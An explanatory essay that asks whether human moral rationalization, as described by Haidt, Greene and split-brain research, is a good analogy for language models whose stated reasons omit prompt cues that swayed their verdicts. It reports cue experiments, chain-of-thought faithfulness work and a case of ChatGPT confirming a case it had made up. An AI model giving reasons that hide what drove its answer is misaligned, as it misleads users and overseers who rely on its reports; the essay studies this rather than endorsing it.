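# Whether human moral rationalization is a good analogy for language model explanation

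## What is being compared

Moral rationalization means justifying a moral verdict with reasons that did not produce it. For example, someone feels at once that a colleague has behaved badly and finds the arguments afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt built a well-known model of moral judgment around this sequence. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give reasons for their moral verdicts, and experimenters have often found that these reasons leave out whatever changed the answer. Many writers describe this in human terms. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that model outputs may be a "structural analog of confabulation". Neuropsychologists use "confabulation" for the sincere, fluent and false accounts that some patients with brain lesions give of their own behaviour.

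The comparison is easy to make and hard to assess, partly because "the model's reasons" can refer to several different pieces of text, and "unfaithful" to more than one fault. An invented case helps to keep them apart. (All its figures are invented too.)

A user asks a model whether a pharmacist should report a colleague's error. In 100 runs, the verdict is "do not report" 40 times. When the user adds "I would find reporting disloyal", the verdict is "do not report" in 75 of 100 new runs. The user's opinion appears in 7 of those 75 rationales. The other 68 are about the colleague's clean record, the lack of harm to the patient, and the benefits of talking to the colleague privately. The added sentence is a cue, meaning a feature of the prompt that shifts the verdict without being a good reason for it. Loyalty may matter here, but the user's feelings about it don't change what the colleague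 did or the risk to the next patient.

Now the person. A retired pharmacist takes calls from younger colleagues who want advice. Over a hundred calls about errors like this one she advises against reporting 40 times. Over another hundred, in which the caller lets slip that reporting would feel disloyal, she advises against it 75 times, and in 7 of those 75 she brings up what the caller said. Asked about the rest, she talks about clean records and quiet words, and she means it. (No psychologist could collect these numbers from one woman, who would remember the earlier calls. The usual method is to question two groups of people, one with the remark and one without, so the human pattern normally belongs to a group.)

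Measured cases can look much like the invented one. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) took multiple-choice puzzles from a pool of 2,116 and added a sentence before each claiming that a domain expert had chosen a specific wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in 1.8 percent of items or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The pattern is real, but these results don't establish how often it occurs in moral advice from a large assistant, because the puzzles had right answers and the three models with published shifts are small, at 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

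### How a model writes a reply

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the network picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the reply ends.

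Suppose a reply so far reads "She should", and the network's next pass gives "report" a probability of 0.6 and "not" a probability of 0.4. Random draws will send about 40 replies in 100 towards "do not report". If the software always took the most probable token, all 100 would continue with "report". Real replies can branch at many points, but a figure like 40 in 100 still comes from one fixed network with a random draw at each step.

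Each token is therefore both output for the user and input for every later pass. Within a single pass, information moves up a fixed stack of layers and cannot go back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that written text is the only way a result from a late layer can re-enter an early one, although later passes can also draw on some internal results of earlier ones. A long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written tokens, which then act as working memory.

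The procedure stays the same when the reply moves from the verdict to the reasons. One network produces both, token by token.

### Where the reasons stand

A model can write a moral rationale before its verdict, as a chain of thought. This reasoning text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, including the verdict. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. A rationale that comes after the verdict is a post-verdict explanation, whether it follows immediately in the same reply ("Do not report. The error harmed nobody...") or comes in a later turn, when the user asks "why?".

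Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, use the labels "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain" for the two orders. A rationale that precedes the verdict has a chance to affect it. One that follows has none, because the verdict is already on the page. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts the second arrangement into two equations:

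Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

X is the prompt, Y the decision and Z the explanation. The two U terms stand for hidden influences, such as habits learned from the training data and chance in the sampling. Y appears in the equation for Z, but not vice versa. The explanation can depend on the decision, the prompt and hidden influences of its own, but the equations don't require it to depend on whatever produced the decision.

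Asking a model "why?" after it has answered introduces a new prompt, unlike an explanation given in the same reply. Eftekharizadeh's prompt began "Why did you choose (X)? Because", which presupposes that the model made a choice and should give a reason for it. Asking later also lets an experimenter insert an answer the model never generated and then ask for the reasons behind it.

Asking a model for its rationale before its answer can also change the answer. In an experiment on housing preferences reported in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking for the rationale first changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices studied, and the direction of the change varied by model. A researcher who asks for reasons first to learn why a model gives an answer may therefore get a different answer from the one they wanted to explain.

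### Two kinds of faithfulness

A rationale has causal faithfulness if the verdict depends on the reasoning written before it, so that changing the reasoning changes the verdict. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, tests for this by feeding in altered reasoning and checking whether the model's position moves. (A move in the subsequent reasoning alone is enough to pass, which makes the criterion looser than asking whether the answer moved.)

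A rationale has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes what determined the verdict, regardless of when the model wrote it. Siegel and colleagues test this by inserting a word into a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. If they counted mentions only when the answer changed, a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. So they measure the correlation, across many insertions, between the answer changing and the explanation mentioning the word. In the pharmacist case, a model that ended every reply with "your opinion may have influenced me" would get a perfect count of mentions but a correlation of zero.

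A rationale can have either property without the other. Suppose that in a run with the disloyalty remark, the model first writes, "The patient came to no harm, the record is clean, a quiet word will do," and then gives the verdict "do not report". If an experimenter replaces this reasoning with reasoning about patient safety and the verdict flips, the original reasoning affected the verdict. But it still omits the remark, which led the model to write down those considerations rather than others.

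Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave models a hint ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is...") and selected chains of thought that did not mention it. They then combined the original question, without the hint, with the reasoning written under the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely for all three of the smaller models they tested, so the reasoning itself carried the hint's influence. However, the language model used to sort the chains caught only 31 percent of the mentions identified by hand, so some of the selected chains may have mentioned the hint.

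In the reverse case, the model answers "do not report" at once and then adds, "I leaned this way because you told me reporting would feel disloyal." If the user's remark did change the answer, this explanation is true. But it has no causal faithfulness, because it came after the answer and could not have affected it. Nobody would hold that against the explanation, or against a person who made the same kind of admission.

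Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a stricter standard. The answer must depend on the steps, and the chain must disclose every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though this requirement is looser because a model can simply reason badly. By that standard, a chain that affects the answer can still be unfaithful. Much of this disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Both sides can accept that the reasoning sometimes carries a cue's effect to the answer without naming the cue.

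The word "rationalization" has a similar problem. In the human definition, a rationalization is faulty because its reasons did not produce the verdict. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the word in that sense for a chain of thought that plays no part because the model has already reached its answer. But experiments with cues mostly count omissions. The 68 silent rationales in the pharmacist case are faulty because of what they omit. If they were written before the verdict, some of them may well have produced it, and those would be misleading but not rationalizations.

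### What a good analogy needs

An argument by analogy compares a familiar system, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the two are alike in certain known respects and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is the person and the target is the language model.

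In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of an analogy's source and target into known likenesses, known differences, and features of the source that nobody has yet established or ruled out in the target. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the Moon. Earth and the Moon are both spherical, which is a known likeness. Only Earth has an atmosphere, which is a known difference. Earth has humans, and it is undecided whether the Moon does. The undecided features make an analogy worth having, and further inquiry should move them into one of the other groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Niels Bohr's model of the atom as a case where this went badly, because the model fitted hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than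 one electron.

The strength of an analogy depends on more than the number of likenesses. Hesse required some observable likeness, a causal link in the source between the likenesses and the inferred feature, and no known essential difference between source and target. For example, we can't infer from the Moon's likeness to Earth that humans could live there, because humans need to breathe and the Moon has no atmosphere. Its smaller size alone would not defeat the inference. Critics replied that a difference is essential only relative to a particular inference. Bartha's account incorporates this point by requiring a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the inferred feature, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target.

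Applied to the pharmacist case, Hesse's sorting gives something like this:

| | The adviser | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Her verdict moves with the caller's opinion, and her reasons seldom mention it | Its verdict moves with the user's opinion, and its reasons seldom mention it |
| Known difference | She remembers earlier calls | Each run starts without the others |
| Known difference | Nobody can rewrite her thoughts halfway and see what she then decides | An experimenter with access to the chain of thought can rewrite it and run the model again |
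| Undecided | Intuition and deliberation may be separate processes | One token generator may or may not contain anything similar |
| Undecided | She may have some inside knowledge of what swayed her | The explanation may or may not draw on what produced the verdict |
| Undecided | Colleagues can hold her to her reasons next time | ? |

The human entries in the left-hand column are less certain than Hesse's entries for the Earth, because psychologists still argue about some of them. An analogy gets weaker the less we know about either side.

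The known likeness in the table is a functional match, meaning that two systems behave alike under the same changes of conditions, whatever goes on inside them. In a mechanistic match, the same kind of internal process would produce the behaviour in both. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning settings with the dual-process theory of the mind, which holds that human judgment comes from two kinds of process, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. The paper calls this parallel "functional rather than mechanistic".

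A functional match supports predictions for the conditions under which somebody has checked it. The adviser and the model respond alike to one remark about loyalty, but that is only weak evidence that they would respond alike to a warning that a disciplinary board will read their reasons. A mechanistic match would be stronger evidence, since the same process should react to the warning in the same way.

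### What people want to infer

Most often, writers want distrust. People have learned to discount fluent moral reasons from each other, and the thought is that model reasons deserve the same discount. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to psychological findings that people can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered. It concludes that a plausible rationale earns a model credit for generating rationales and none for explaining decisions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reaches a similar position from model behaviour alone. In that study of how models guess an author's age, DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, with some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114. Yet in separate sessions, where it did not know the answer, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest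 stated confidence of the six models. The fine self-criticism was no sign of better judgment. (The sessions shared no memory, so this is no evidence of a failure to learn.)

Distrust hardly needs the analogy, then. Direct tests on models support it, and would support it if people were perfectly candid.

The case for tolerance relies much more on the human side of the comparison. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's answer to "why?" comes from another round of next-token prediction and is a story about the subject matter, which can be correct without tracing the mechanism. It adds that the structure "seems the same in human cognition", where the explaining process has no access to the brain's workings either. On this view, a user could treat "the patient came to no harm" as they would if the retired pharmacist had said it, and ask whether it is true and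 whether it matters. That is reasonable but incomplete, because people tolerate rationalization in each other partly because stated reasons have consequences. A colleague can quote the adviser's reasons back to her next month, and she will feel some pressure to be consistent or to explain the change. If a model's reasons don't constrain its later verdicts in this way, part of the case for tolerance is missing.

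The analogy between people and models needs to be closest when it is used to borrow remedies. People who judge hastily are often advised to think before deciding. Halimeh and colleagues tested a comparable remedy on 3,600 model-driven shopping agents, with reasoning either off or set high. On average, more reasoning made the agents less susceptible to preselected default options but more susceptible to information about what other shoppers had chosen. The effects varied a good deal between models, and choosing groceries differs from resolving a moral dilemma. Still, the disloyalty remark is also a form of social influence, so someone who turned up the reasoning setting to protect the pharmacist's verdict from it could raise the figure above 75 in 100.

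## How moral rationalization works in people

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that a person's private reasoning seldom changes their moral judgments. The leading researchers on moral development, above all the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, had treated moral judgment as the product of conscious reasoning. Haidt proposed that the judgment usually comes first and the reasoning follows, and he called this the social intuitionist model.

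### Haidt's account, link by link

The argument depends on how Haidt defines moral reasoning and moral intuition. He defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that moves in steps from information about people to a moral judgment, with the person aware of at least some of the steps. A moral intuition is a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval but no awareness of having weighed evidence. Haidt counts both as forms of cognition, so he is not contrasting thinking with emotion.

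In the example of the retired pharmacist, a younger colleague calls her and describes a dispensing error (the eliciting situation). The pharmacist feels at once, without effort, that reporting the man would be wrong (the intuitive judgment link). When the caller asks why, she looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has (the post hoc reasoning link).

Her arguments may then change the caller's mind. Haidt calls this reasoned persuasion, though he suspects that logic has little to do with it. He thinks an argument works when it triggers a new intuition in the listener, for example by getting the caller to picture the man's face after thirty clean years. Social persuasion needs no argument. A listener's verdict moves toward a side merely because a friend or ally has taken it. Social persuasion would cover the caller's remark about disloyalty, which tells the adviser where he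 stands before she has said anything. Haidt's account therefore predicts both parts of the invented pattern, that the remark moves her verdict and that her reasons, which she assembles afterwards for other purposes, don't mention it.

To those four core links, Haidt added two for private reasoning, which he expected to be less common. In reasoned judgment, a person reasons to a verdict that contradicts their first intuition, mostly when that intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. A strong intuition tends to persist, so the person states one judgment but still feels the other. In private reflection, thinking about the case brings up a second intuition that conflicts with the first. For instance, the adviser might imagine being the next patient. She then follows the stronger intuition or applies a rule to choose between them.

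In Haidt's account, reasoning has a large role, but mainly in influencing other people's judgments. He denies only that people's reasoning often directly causes their own. He presented this as a plausible alternative to the older view rather than an established fact, and only as a description of how people judge.

### Four grounds for doubting the reasons

Haidt's first argument is that people make quick, automatic evaluations all the time. They register words, faces and photographs as good or bad within about a quarter of a second. The impressions they form after watching a stranger for five seconds nearly match those they form after watching for much longer. Haidt infers that moral judgments probably arise in the same way. As he acknowledges, most of this evidence comes from outside morality. Liking a face is also simpler than deciding whether to report a colleague.

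He adds that people usually reason about moral matters the way a lawyer defends a client, because they want to agree with their friends and protect their existing commitments.

The third ground is that people make up explanations after the fact and take them for reports of what happened, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued about behaviour in general. Haidt adds that every culture supplies accepted reasons for praise and blame, and people draw on these when asked to justify a moral verdict. In his best example, young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will get punished. But the psychologist Elliot Turiel found that they call hitting and hair-pulling wrong whether or not anyone punishes them, which they would not do if they judged by that rule. The child has given a reason that sounds right, perhaps one heard from a parent. This is good evidence because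 it tests the stated rule in a case where following it would lead to a different verdict, and an experimenter can run the same test on a language model.

Haidt's last argument is that moral action is more closely related to moral emotion than to moral reasoning. Psychopaths know the rules and understand the harm they do, but don't care. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose, still know moral rules but lose most of their emotional responses, and they make disastrous decisions in real life. This argument is less relevant to rationalization than his others because it concerns how people act rather than how they judge. Haidt also reports that these patients respond normally to hypothetical moral dilemmas, so people can apparently make ordinary judgments about such cases even after losing much of their emotional response.

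### Moral dumbfounding

If people's moral verdicts don't depend on the reasons they give, the verdicts should remain when those reasons are removed. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) tested this in interviews. The report appeared in a Lund University psychology department series and never in a journal, but its finding became one of the best known in moral psychology.

"Moral Dumbfounding: When Intuition Finds No Reason" (Haidt, Björklund and Murphy, 2000) describes two stories about taboo acts that harm nobody. In one, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In the other, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. For comparison, participants also judged dilemmas involving harm, including Kohlberg's case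 of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

After each verdict the interviewer asked for reasons and played devil's advocate. People who condemned the siblings mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. They predicted emotional damage, although the story rules it out. The interviewer mainly replied that no harm was done and that disgust does not make an act wrong. The share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent by the end, but the other 68 percent still condemned it. Many finished with something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Participants said they were at a loss in this way significantly more often about the siblings than about Heinz. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance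 of a judgment without supporting reasons".

The 68 percent includes everyone who kept the verdict. Some of them may have lost the argument with the interviewer and still had a reason, so the figure doesn't measure dumbfounding in that sense. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) reports that in later interviews by Haidt and Matthew Hersh, between 7 and 60 percent of participants were dumbfounded, depending on the story and the participants' politics.

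Dumbfounding is also different from rationalization. It happens when rationalization fails and the person keeps the verdict after running out of justifications. The language model's 68 silent rationales in the pharmacist case differ from dumbfounding because they are fluent and nobody challenged them. To run the dumbfounding experiment on a model, someone would have to rebut its reasons one at a time and see whether it still answered "do not report".

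*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) names moral dumbfounding, people's inability to explain their strong moral convictions, as a central motivation for the intuitionist challenge to Kohlberg. Yet a doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), observed that the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study in 2000.

### Did the participants really have no reasons?

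Perhaps the participants didn't believe the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, gave it to 24 students and asked them to rate how believable its reassurances were, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (a mean of 83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (about 25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one reassurance at 40 or below.

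Their next study showed how an interview can produce dumbfounding in people who have reasons. Of 28 students, 21 condemned the act. The interviewer put the usual counterarguments to 19 of these, ending with the statement that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. On average, the students picked about two harm-based reasons from a prepared list before the challenge and 0.28 afterwards. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose the option that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. These responses resembled what Haidt's interviewers had seen. But when the experimenter asked at the end what the students were actually able to believe, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

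Ten students had also appealed to a rule, for example that incest is immoral in itself. The absence of harm doesn't rebut such a rule, yet seven of the ten later said they had no strong reason. When the experimenter pointed out contradictions in 17 students' answers, all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Six couldn't say why they had done it. Most of the others said they had felt under pressure or had thought the interviewer wanted answers that assumed no harm.

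The interview had changed what people said much more than what they believed. Experimenters usually judge language models by their stated reasons too, and may ask for those reasons with a leading question, so they may miss a reason that influenced the model's judgment.

Haidt could reply that disbelief in the happy ending may itself be a rationalization, in which a student feels that the act is wrong and therefore decides that it must do harm. Royzman and colleagues reduced this risk in their first study by not asking for a verdict, though the students could still have reached one silently. Haidt could also cite cases in which participants agreed that there was no harm. In interviews in Brazil and the United States, he and two colleagues described acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong.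 Their discomfort at the thought of watching an act predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. Disbelief can't explain these results, but participants may have been applying a rule against disrespect.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to allow for both kinds of reason. They asked 53 students for verdicts, and four weeks later asked what the students believed about the story and which moral principles they accepted. Only 14 students had no supporting reason by these standards. Three of the 14 condemned the siblings, and one of the three stuck to that verdict in the stubborn and puzzled way that the definition requires. The university lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* object that one clear case still counts as dumbfounding. They also point out that Björklund and colleagues had predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over harmful acts, and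 that Royzman and colleagues never tested this prediction.

Stanley and colleagues suggest that people who accept every word of the story could still have a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. The siblings took a risk, since they could not know beforehand that it would end well. We similarly blame drunk drivers for the risk they took, even when they get home without harming anyone. The researchers asked 238 people about milder versions of the two taboo stories (the siblings became first cousins). The more likely people thought it was that harm could have resulted, the more wrong they judged the act, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story.

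Causation could run either way in a correlation like this, an objection Haidt had already made to earlier work by Turiel and colleagues. They had found that people who believe life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and took the belief to be the reason. Haidt answered that people might just as well hold the belief because they oppose abortion. Stanley and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, drawing participants' attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. Participants then judged the acts more severely. So thinking about risk can change a moral judgment, but this does not establish that it produces the initial condemnation, which in most people comes immediately.

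Dumbfounding has held up better than some critics expected. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, Cillian McHugh and colleagues replicated it in 2017 and have extended the work since. In their first study, the taboo stories differed clearly from Heinz and from the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. The difference was weaker in their later online studies, and *Moral Dumbfounding* suggests that participants may have hurried. In 2023, McHugh and other colleagues found dumbfounding in China, in India, and in the Middle East and North Africa, though the stories that caused it varied. In the samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, the trolley problem appeared to cause the most. This is awkward for Haidt, because it suggests that people can be dumbfounded even when they have an obvious reason for condemnation, in this case a death.

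The strongest evidence for Haidt's view may be a result that he and Björklund described in 2008. They gave half their participants an attention task during the interview. The task increased dumbfounding but did not affect the verdicts or how easily the interviewer could persuade people. If finding reasons takes attention and reaching a verdict does not, the two are probably separate mental processes. McHugh and colleagues later found that such a task reduces reasoning in general, but their results for the sibling story were inconclusive.

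All this evidence concerns shocking taboos. Stanley and colleagues doubt that anyone is dumbfounded about ordinary wrongs such as dishonesty or unfairness, and the pharmacist's question is about an ordinary wrong.

### Greene's account: deliberation with its own verdict

Haidt gives private deliberation a small role in moral judgment, while the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene gives it a larger one. Greene uses dilemmas such as the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push someone into its path. A utilitarian verdict permits the push based on its consequences, because five lives outweigh one, whereas a deontological verdict forbids it based on the nature of the act.

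In Greene's theory, as De Neys (2023) describes it in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, intuition produces an immediate response against harming someone, while deliberation weighs the costs and benefits and reaches the opposite verdict. Giving the utilitarian answer therefore takes effort, because the person has to override the first response. This differs from Haidt's account, in which deliberation normally supports intuition.

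Greene's account changes which rationales are rationalizations. Suppose the adviser's first reaction is against informing on a colleague, but she then thinks about how many prescriptions he fills in a week and what his next error might do. If she concludes "report him" and cites the danger to patients, she is giving the reason that produced her verdict. If she stays with "don't report him" and cites his clean record, she may be justifying her first reaction after the fact. Greene has argued that much deontological philosophy is rationalization of this sort. Someone who applied his account to a language model would therefore expect its rationales to be more accurate for some verdicts than for others, a difference that an average over all verdicts would hide.

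Reaction times were part of the early support for Greene's theory, but a group led by McGuire reanalysed the data, and Greene (2009) conceded that they had overturned his interpretation. He maintained that later behavioural studies, brain imaging and studies of patients still supported the theory. The patient studies are the strongest evidence. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage are far more willing than others to approve of the push, while people with damage to the hippocampus, which helps in imagining outcomes, strongly tend to disapprove of it. These opposite effects are hard to explain if a single process produces both verdicts. Greene has since dropped the claim that the utilitarian verdict is reliably slower, but he still holds that the two verdicts have different sources.

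### The general theory, and De Neys's objection

Greene's account applies a general claim about thinking to morality. In the dual-process theory of Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, as De Neys presents it, people rely on intuition by default and deliberate only when needed. Deliberation takes time and effort, so people often don't bother. In one of De Neys's examples, you win a prize if you draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has 1 red marble among 10, and the large tray has 9 among 100. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9 percent chance of winning and the small tray gives them 10 percent. According to the theory, intuition responds to the number of red marbles, and only deliberation takes the ratio into account. Evans and Stanovich's claim concerns problems on which intuition and deliberation give different answers,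 and they don't say that intuition is always wrong or deliberation always right.

De Neys objects to an assumption in this picture, which he calls exclusivity, that intuition cannot produce the answers the theory assigns to deliberation. If that were true, people who had no chance to deliberate would rarely give those answers. But in one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, time pressure and similar constraints lowered the share of correct answers, which the theory credits to deliberation, only from 62 to 52 percent.

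Experiments that ask for two responses test the dual-process view more directly. Participants first answer as fast as they can, often while also holding something in memory. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind for the ball, but the right answer is five. Most people who get it right say "five" both times, whereas on the dual-process view they should say "ten" first and then correct themselves. De Neys reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas, where people who settle on the utilitarian verdict have typically already given it in their hurried first response.

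People who give the supposedly intuitive answer take longer and are less confident when a problem involves a conflict than when a similar problem doesn't. (Whether to kill five people to save one is a moral problem without a conflict.) The effect persists when they have little room to deliberate, so they too seem to register both answers. Some studies did not find the effect.

De Neys also finds the theory circular. Deliberation is supposed to start when the intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one, but nobody can notice that conflict until deliberation has produced an answer. Adding a third system to detect conflicts doesn't help, because it would also have to wait for the deliberate answer. Running both processes all the time would avoid the circularity but waste effort on easy questions. The problem goes away if intuition can produce both answers, because they can then conflict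 before deliberation begins.

Defenders of dual-process theories have replied that recent theories of reasoning do not depend on exclusivity. Deliberation could also affect the verdict by deciding between two answers that intuition has produced. De Neys accepts that deliberation sometimes changes an answer, and that no time limit, however short, can prove that a participant did not deliberate. His evidence therefore counts against a strict division of labour between intuition and deliberation, but does not show that deliberation has no effect.

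He also leaves open whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Some psychologists favour a single process that people can run with more or less effort, and his criticism applies to their view too. It is therefore not settled that people have two processes and the model only one.

### What there is to compare

"Human moral rationalization" could refer to any of these accounts, and a language model could fit one but not the others. The accounts differ on five features.

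- Separate processes. Haidt has one process for the verdict and another for its defence, while Greene lets each process reach a verdict. Haidt's own list of contrasts is hard to apply to a language model. He describes reasoning as something that could run on any rule-following machine, and intuition as dependent on a particular brain and body. But he also puts pattern matching and parallel distributed processing under intuition, and both are good descriptions of a neural network.

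- Access to the cause of the verdict. In Haidt's account people are aware of an intuition's result but not of how it arose, and they wrongly believe that their reasoning led them to it. The students in the study by Royzman and colleagues knew more than they had told the interviewer. A false rationale can come from either condition, and only the first is ignorance.

- The causal role of reasons. Haidt thinks that a person's reasons rarely produce that person's verdict. Greene thinks they often do when the verdict is utilitarian, and Stanley and colleagues have evidence that thoughts about risk affect even the verdicts that Haidt took to be pure intuition.

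- Motive. Haidt's lawyer has a client to serve, such as a friendship or a cherished belief. He allows that people may reason objectively when they have time, want to be accurate and have no earlier verdict to defend. Whether anything in a language model corresponds to a client is a separate question from whether its reasons are true.

- Later effects. Reasons can change the listener, and sometimes the speaker. Haidt notes that making people search for reasons can shift their attitudes for a while, much as asking for a rationale first changed some models' choices about housing. The psychologist Fiery Cushman has argued that rationalizing is useful to the person who does it.

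When a model explains its verdict afterward, the order matches Haidt's post hoc link, in which judgment comes before reasoning. A chain of thought that carries a cue's influence to the verdict has the reverse order. Its closest human case is an adviser who deliberates sincerely, but whose caller has influenced what she thinks about.

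## Whether one token generator can contain two processes

In Haidt's account of moral judgment, one mental process reaches the verdict and another defends it. A language model writes both with the same network, one token after another. This suggests a short argument that model explanation differs in kind from human rationalization:

1. Moral rationalization needs one process that produces the verdict and another that produces the reasons.
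2. A language model has only one process, which is generating tokens.
3. Therefore, a language model cannot rationalize.

The conclusion wouldn't make the model's reasons any better. In the invented pharmacist case, 68 of 75 rationales would still leave out the remark about disloyalty. But the cause of the omission would be unlike anything in the retired pharmacist's thinking, and we could learn little about it from research on people.

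The argument works only if "process" means the same thing in both premises, but the word can mean either a task or the machinery that performs it. If it means a task, premise 1 is plausible, because reaching a verdict and justifying it are separate tasks, but one model can do both. Premise 2 is plausible if "process" means machinery, because the model has one network, but then it is unclear why rationalization should need two machines. A letter explaining why an application was refused can be false whether the clerk who refused it or a second clerk writes it. Dual-process theorists use "process" in an intermediate sense, to mean a kind of thinking, and hold that one brain carries out two kinds. The argument is most likely to succeed in that sense.

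### Sarkar: an explanation is another run of the model

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) gives a more technical version. Suppose a model has answered "do not report" and the user asks why. The software runs the network again to predict the tokens of a suitable reply. No step in this procedure examines the computation that produced the verdict. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to information such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the values the network computes internally during a run). If the model can't access this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it.

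Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, since the network reads the request before answering, but that the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism that produced the answer. He therefore objects even to the name "post-hoc rationalisation", which he thinks implies more introspection than the model engages in. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the output they are about.

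One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. That answer came from the same generator as the made-up cases and deserved no more trust than they did.

The argument needs more than the fact that the explanation comes from another run, because every token comes from another run. When a model writes "She should not report him", it produces "not" in one run and "report" in the next, but the words form one verdict because the later run takes the earlier words as input. How closely an explanation is connected to a verdict likewise depends on how much the later run receives from the earlier ones. It receives all the text and can also use some of their internal results. Sarkar's conclusion therefore depends on whether the condition in his "if" holds, and experiments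 on introspection are needed to test whether the relevant information gets through.

Hardly any human rationale describes the mechanism behind it, so people fail Sarkar's standard too. He himself notes that when people explain human behaviour, they rarely mention low-level psychological or neural events, and that their explanations still serve everyday purposes well. The standard therefore gives no reason to think that models differ from people. It does separate a model's explanations from the output of technical tools such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Sarkar's main worry is that users will confuse the two. He proposes that a system asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

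### Patients whose actor and explainer are separate

In some people, the part of the brain that acts and the part that explains are physically separate. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech.

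In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed two pictures at once to a split-brain patient known as P.S. His left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When he pointed to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His right hemisphere had probably chosen the shovel because of the snow. His left hemisphere, which had to answer the question, could see the shovel but had not seen the snow, and he gave a reason that fitted the claw.

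Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of the person's own actions afterward. Researchers still argue about how completely the surgery divides a mind, and choosing a picture is not a moral judgment. But P.S. is the clearest human example of premise 1, in which one mechanism acts and another explains the action.

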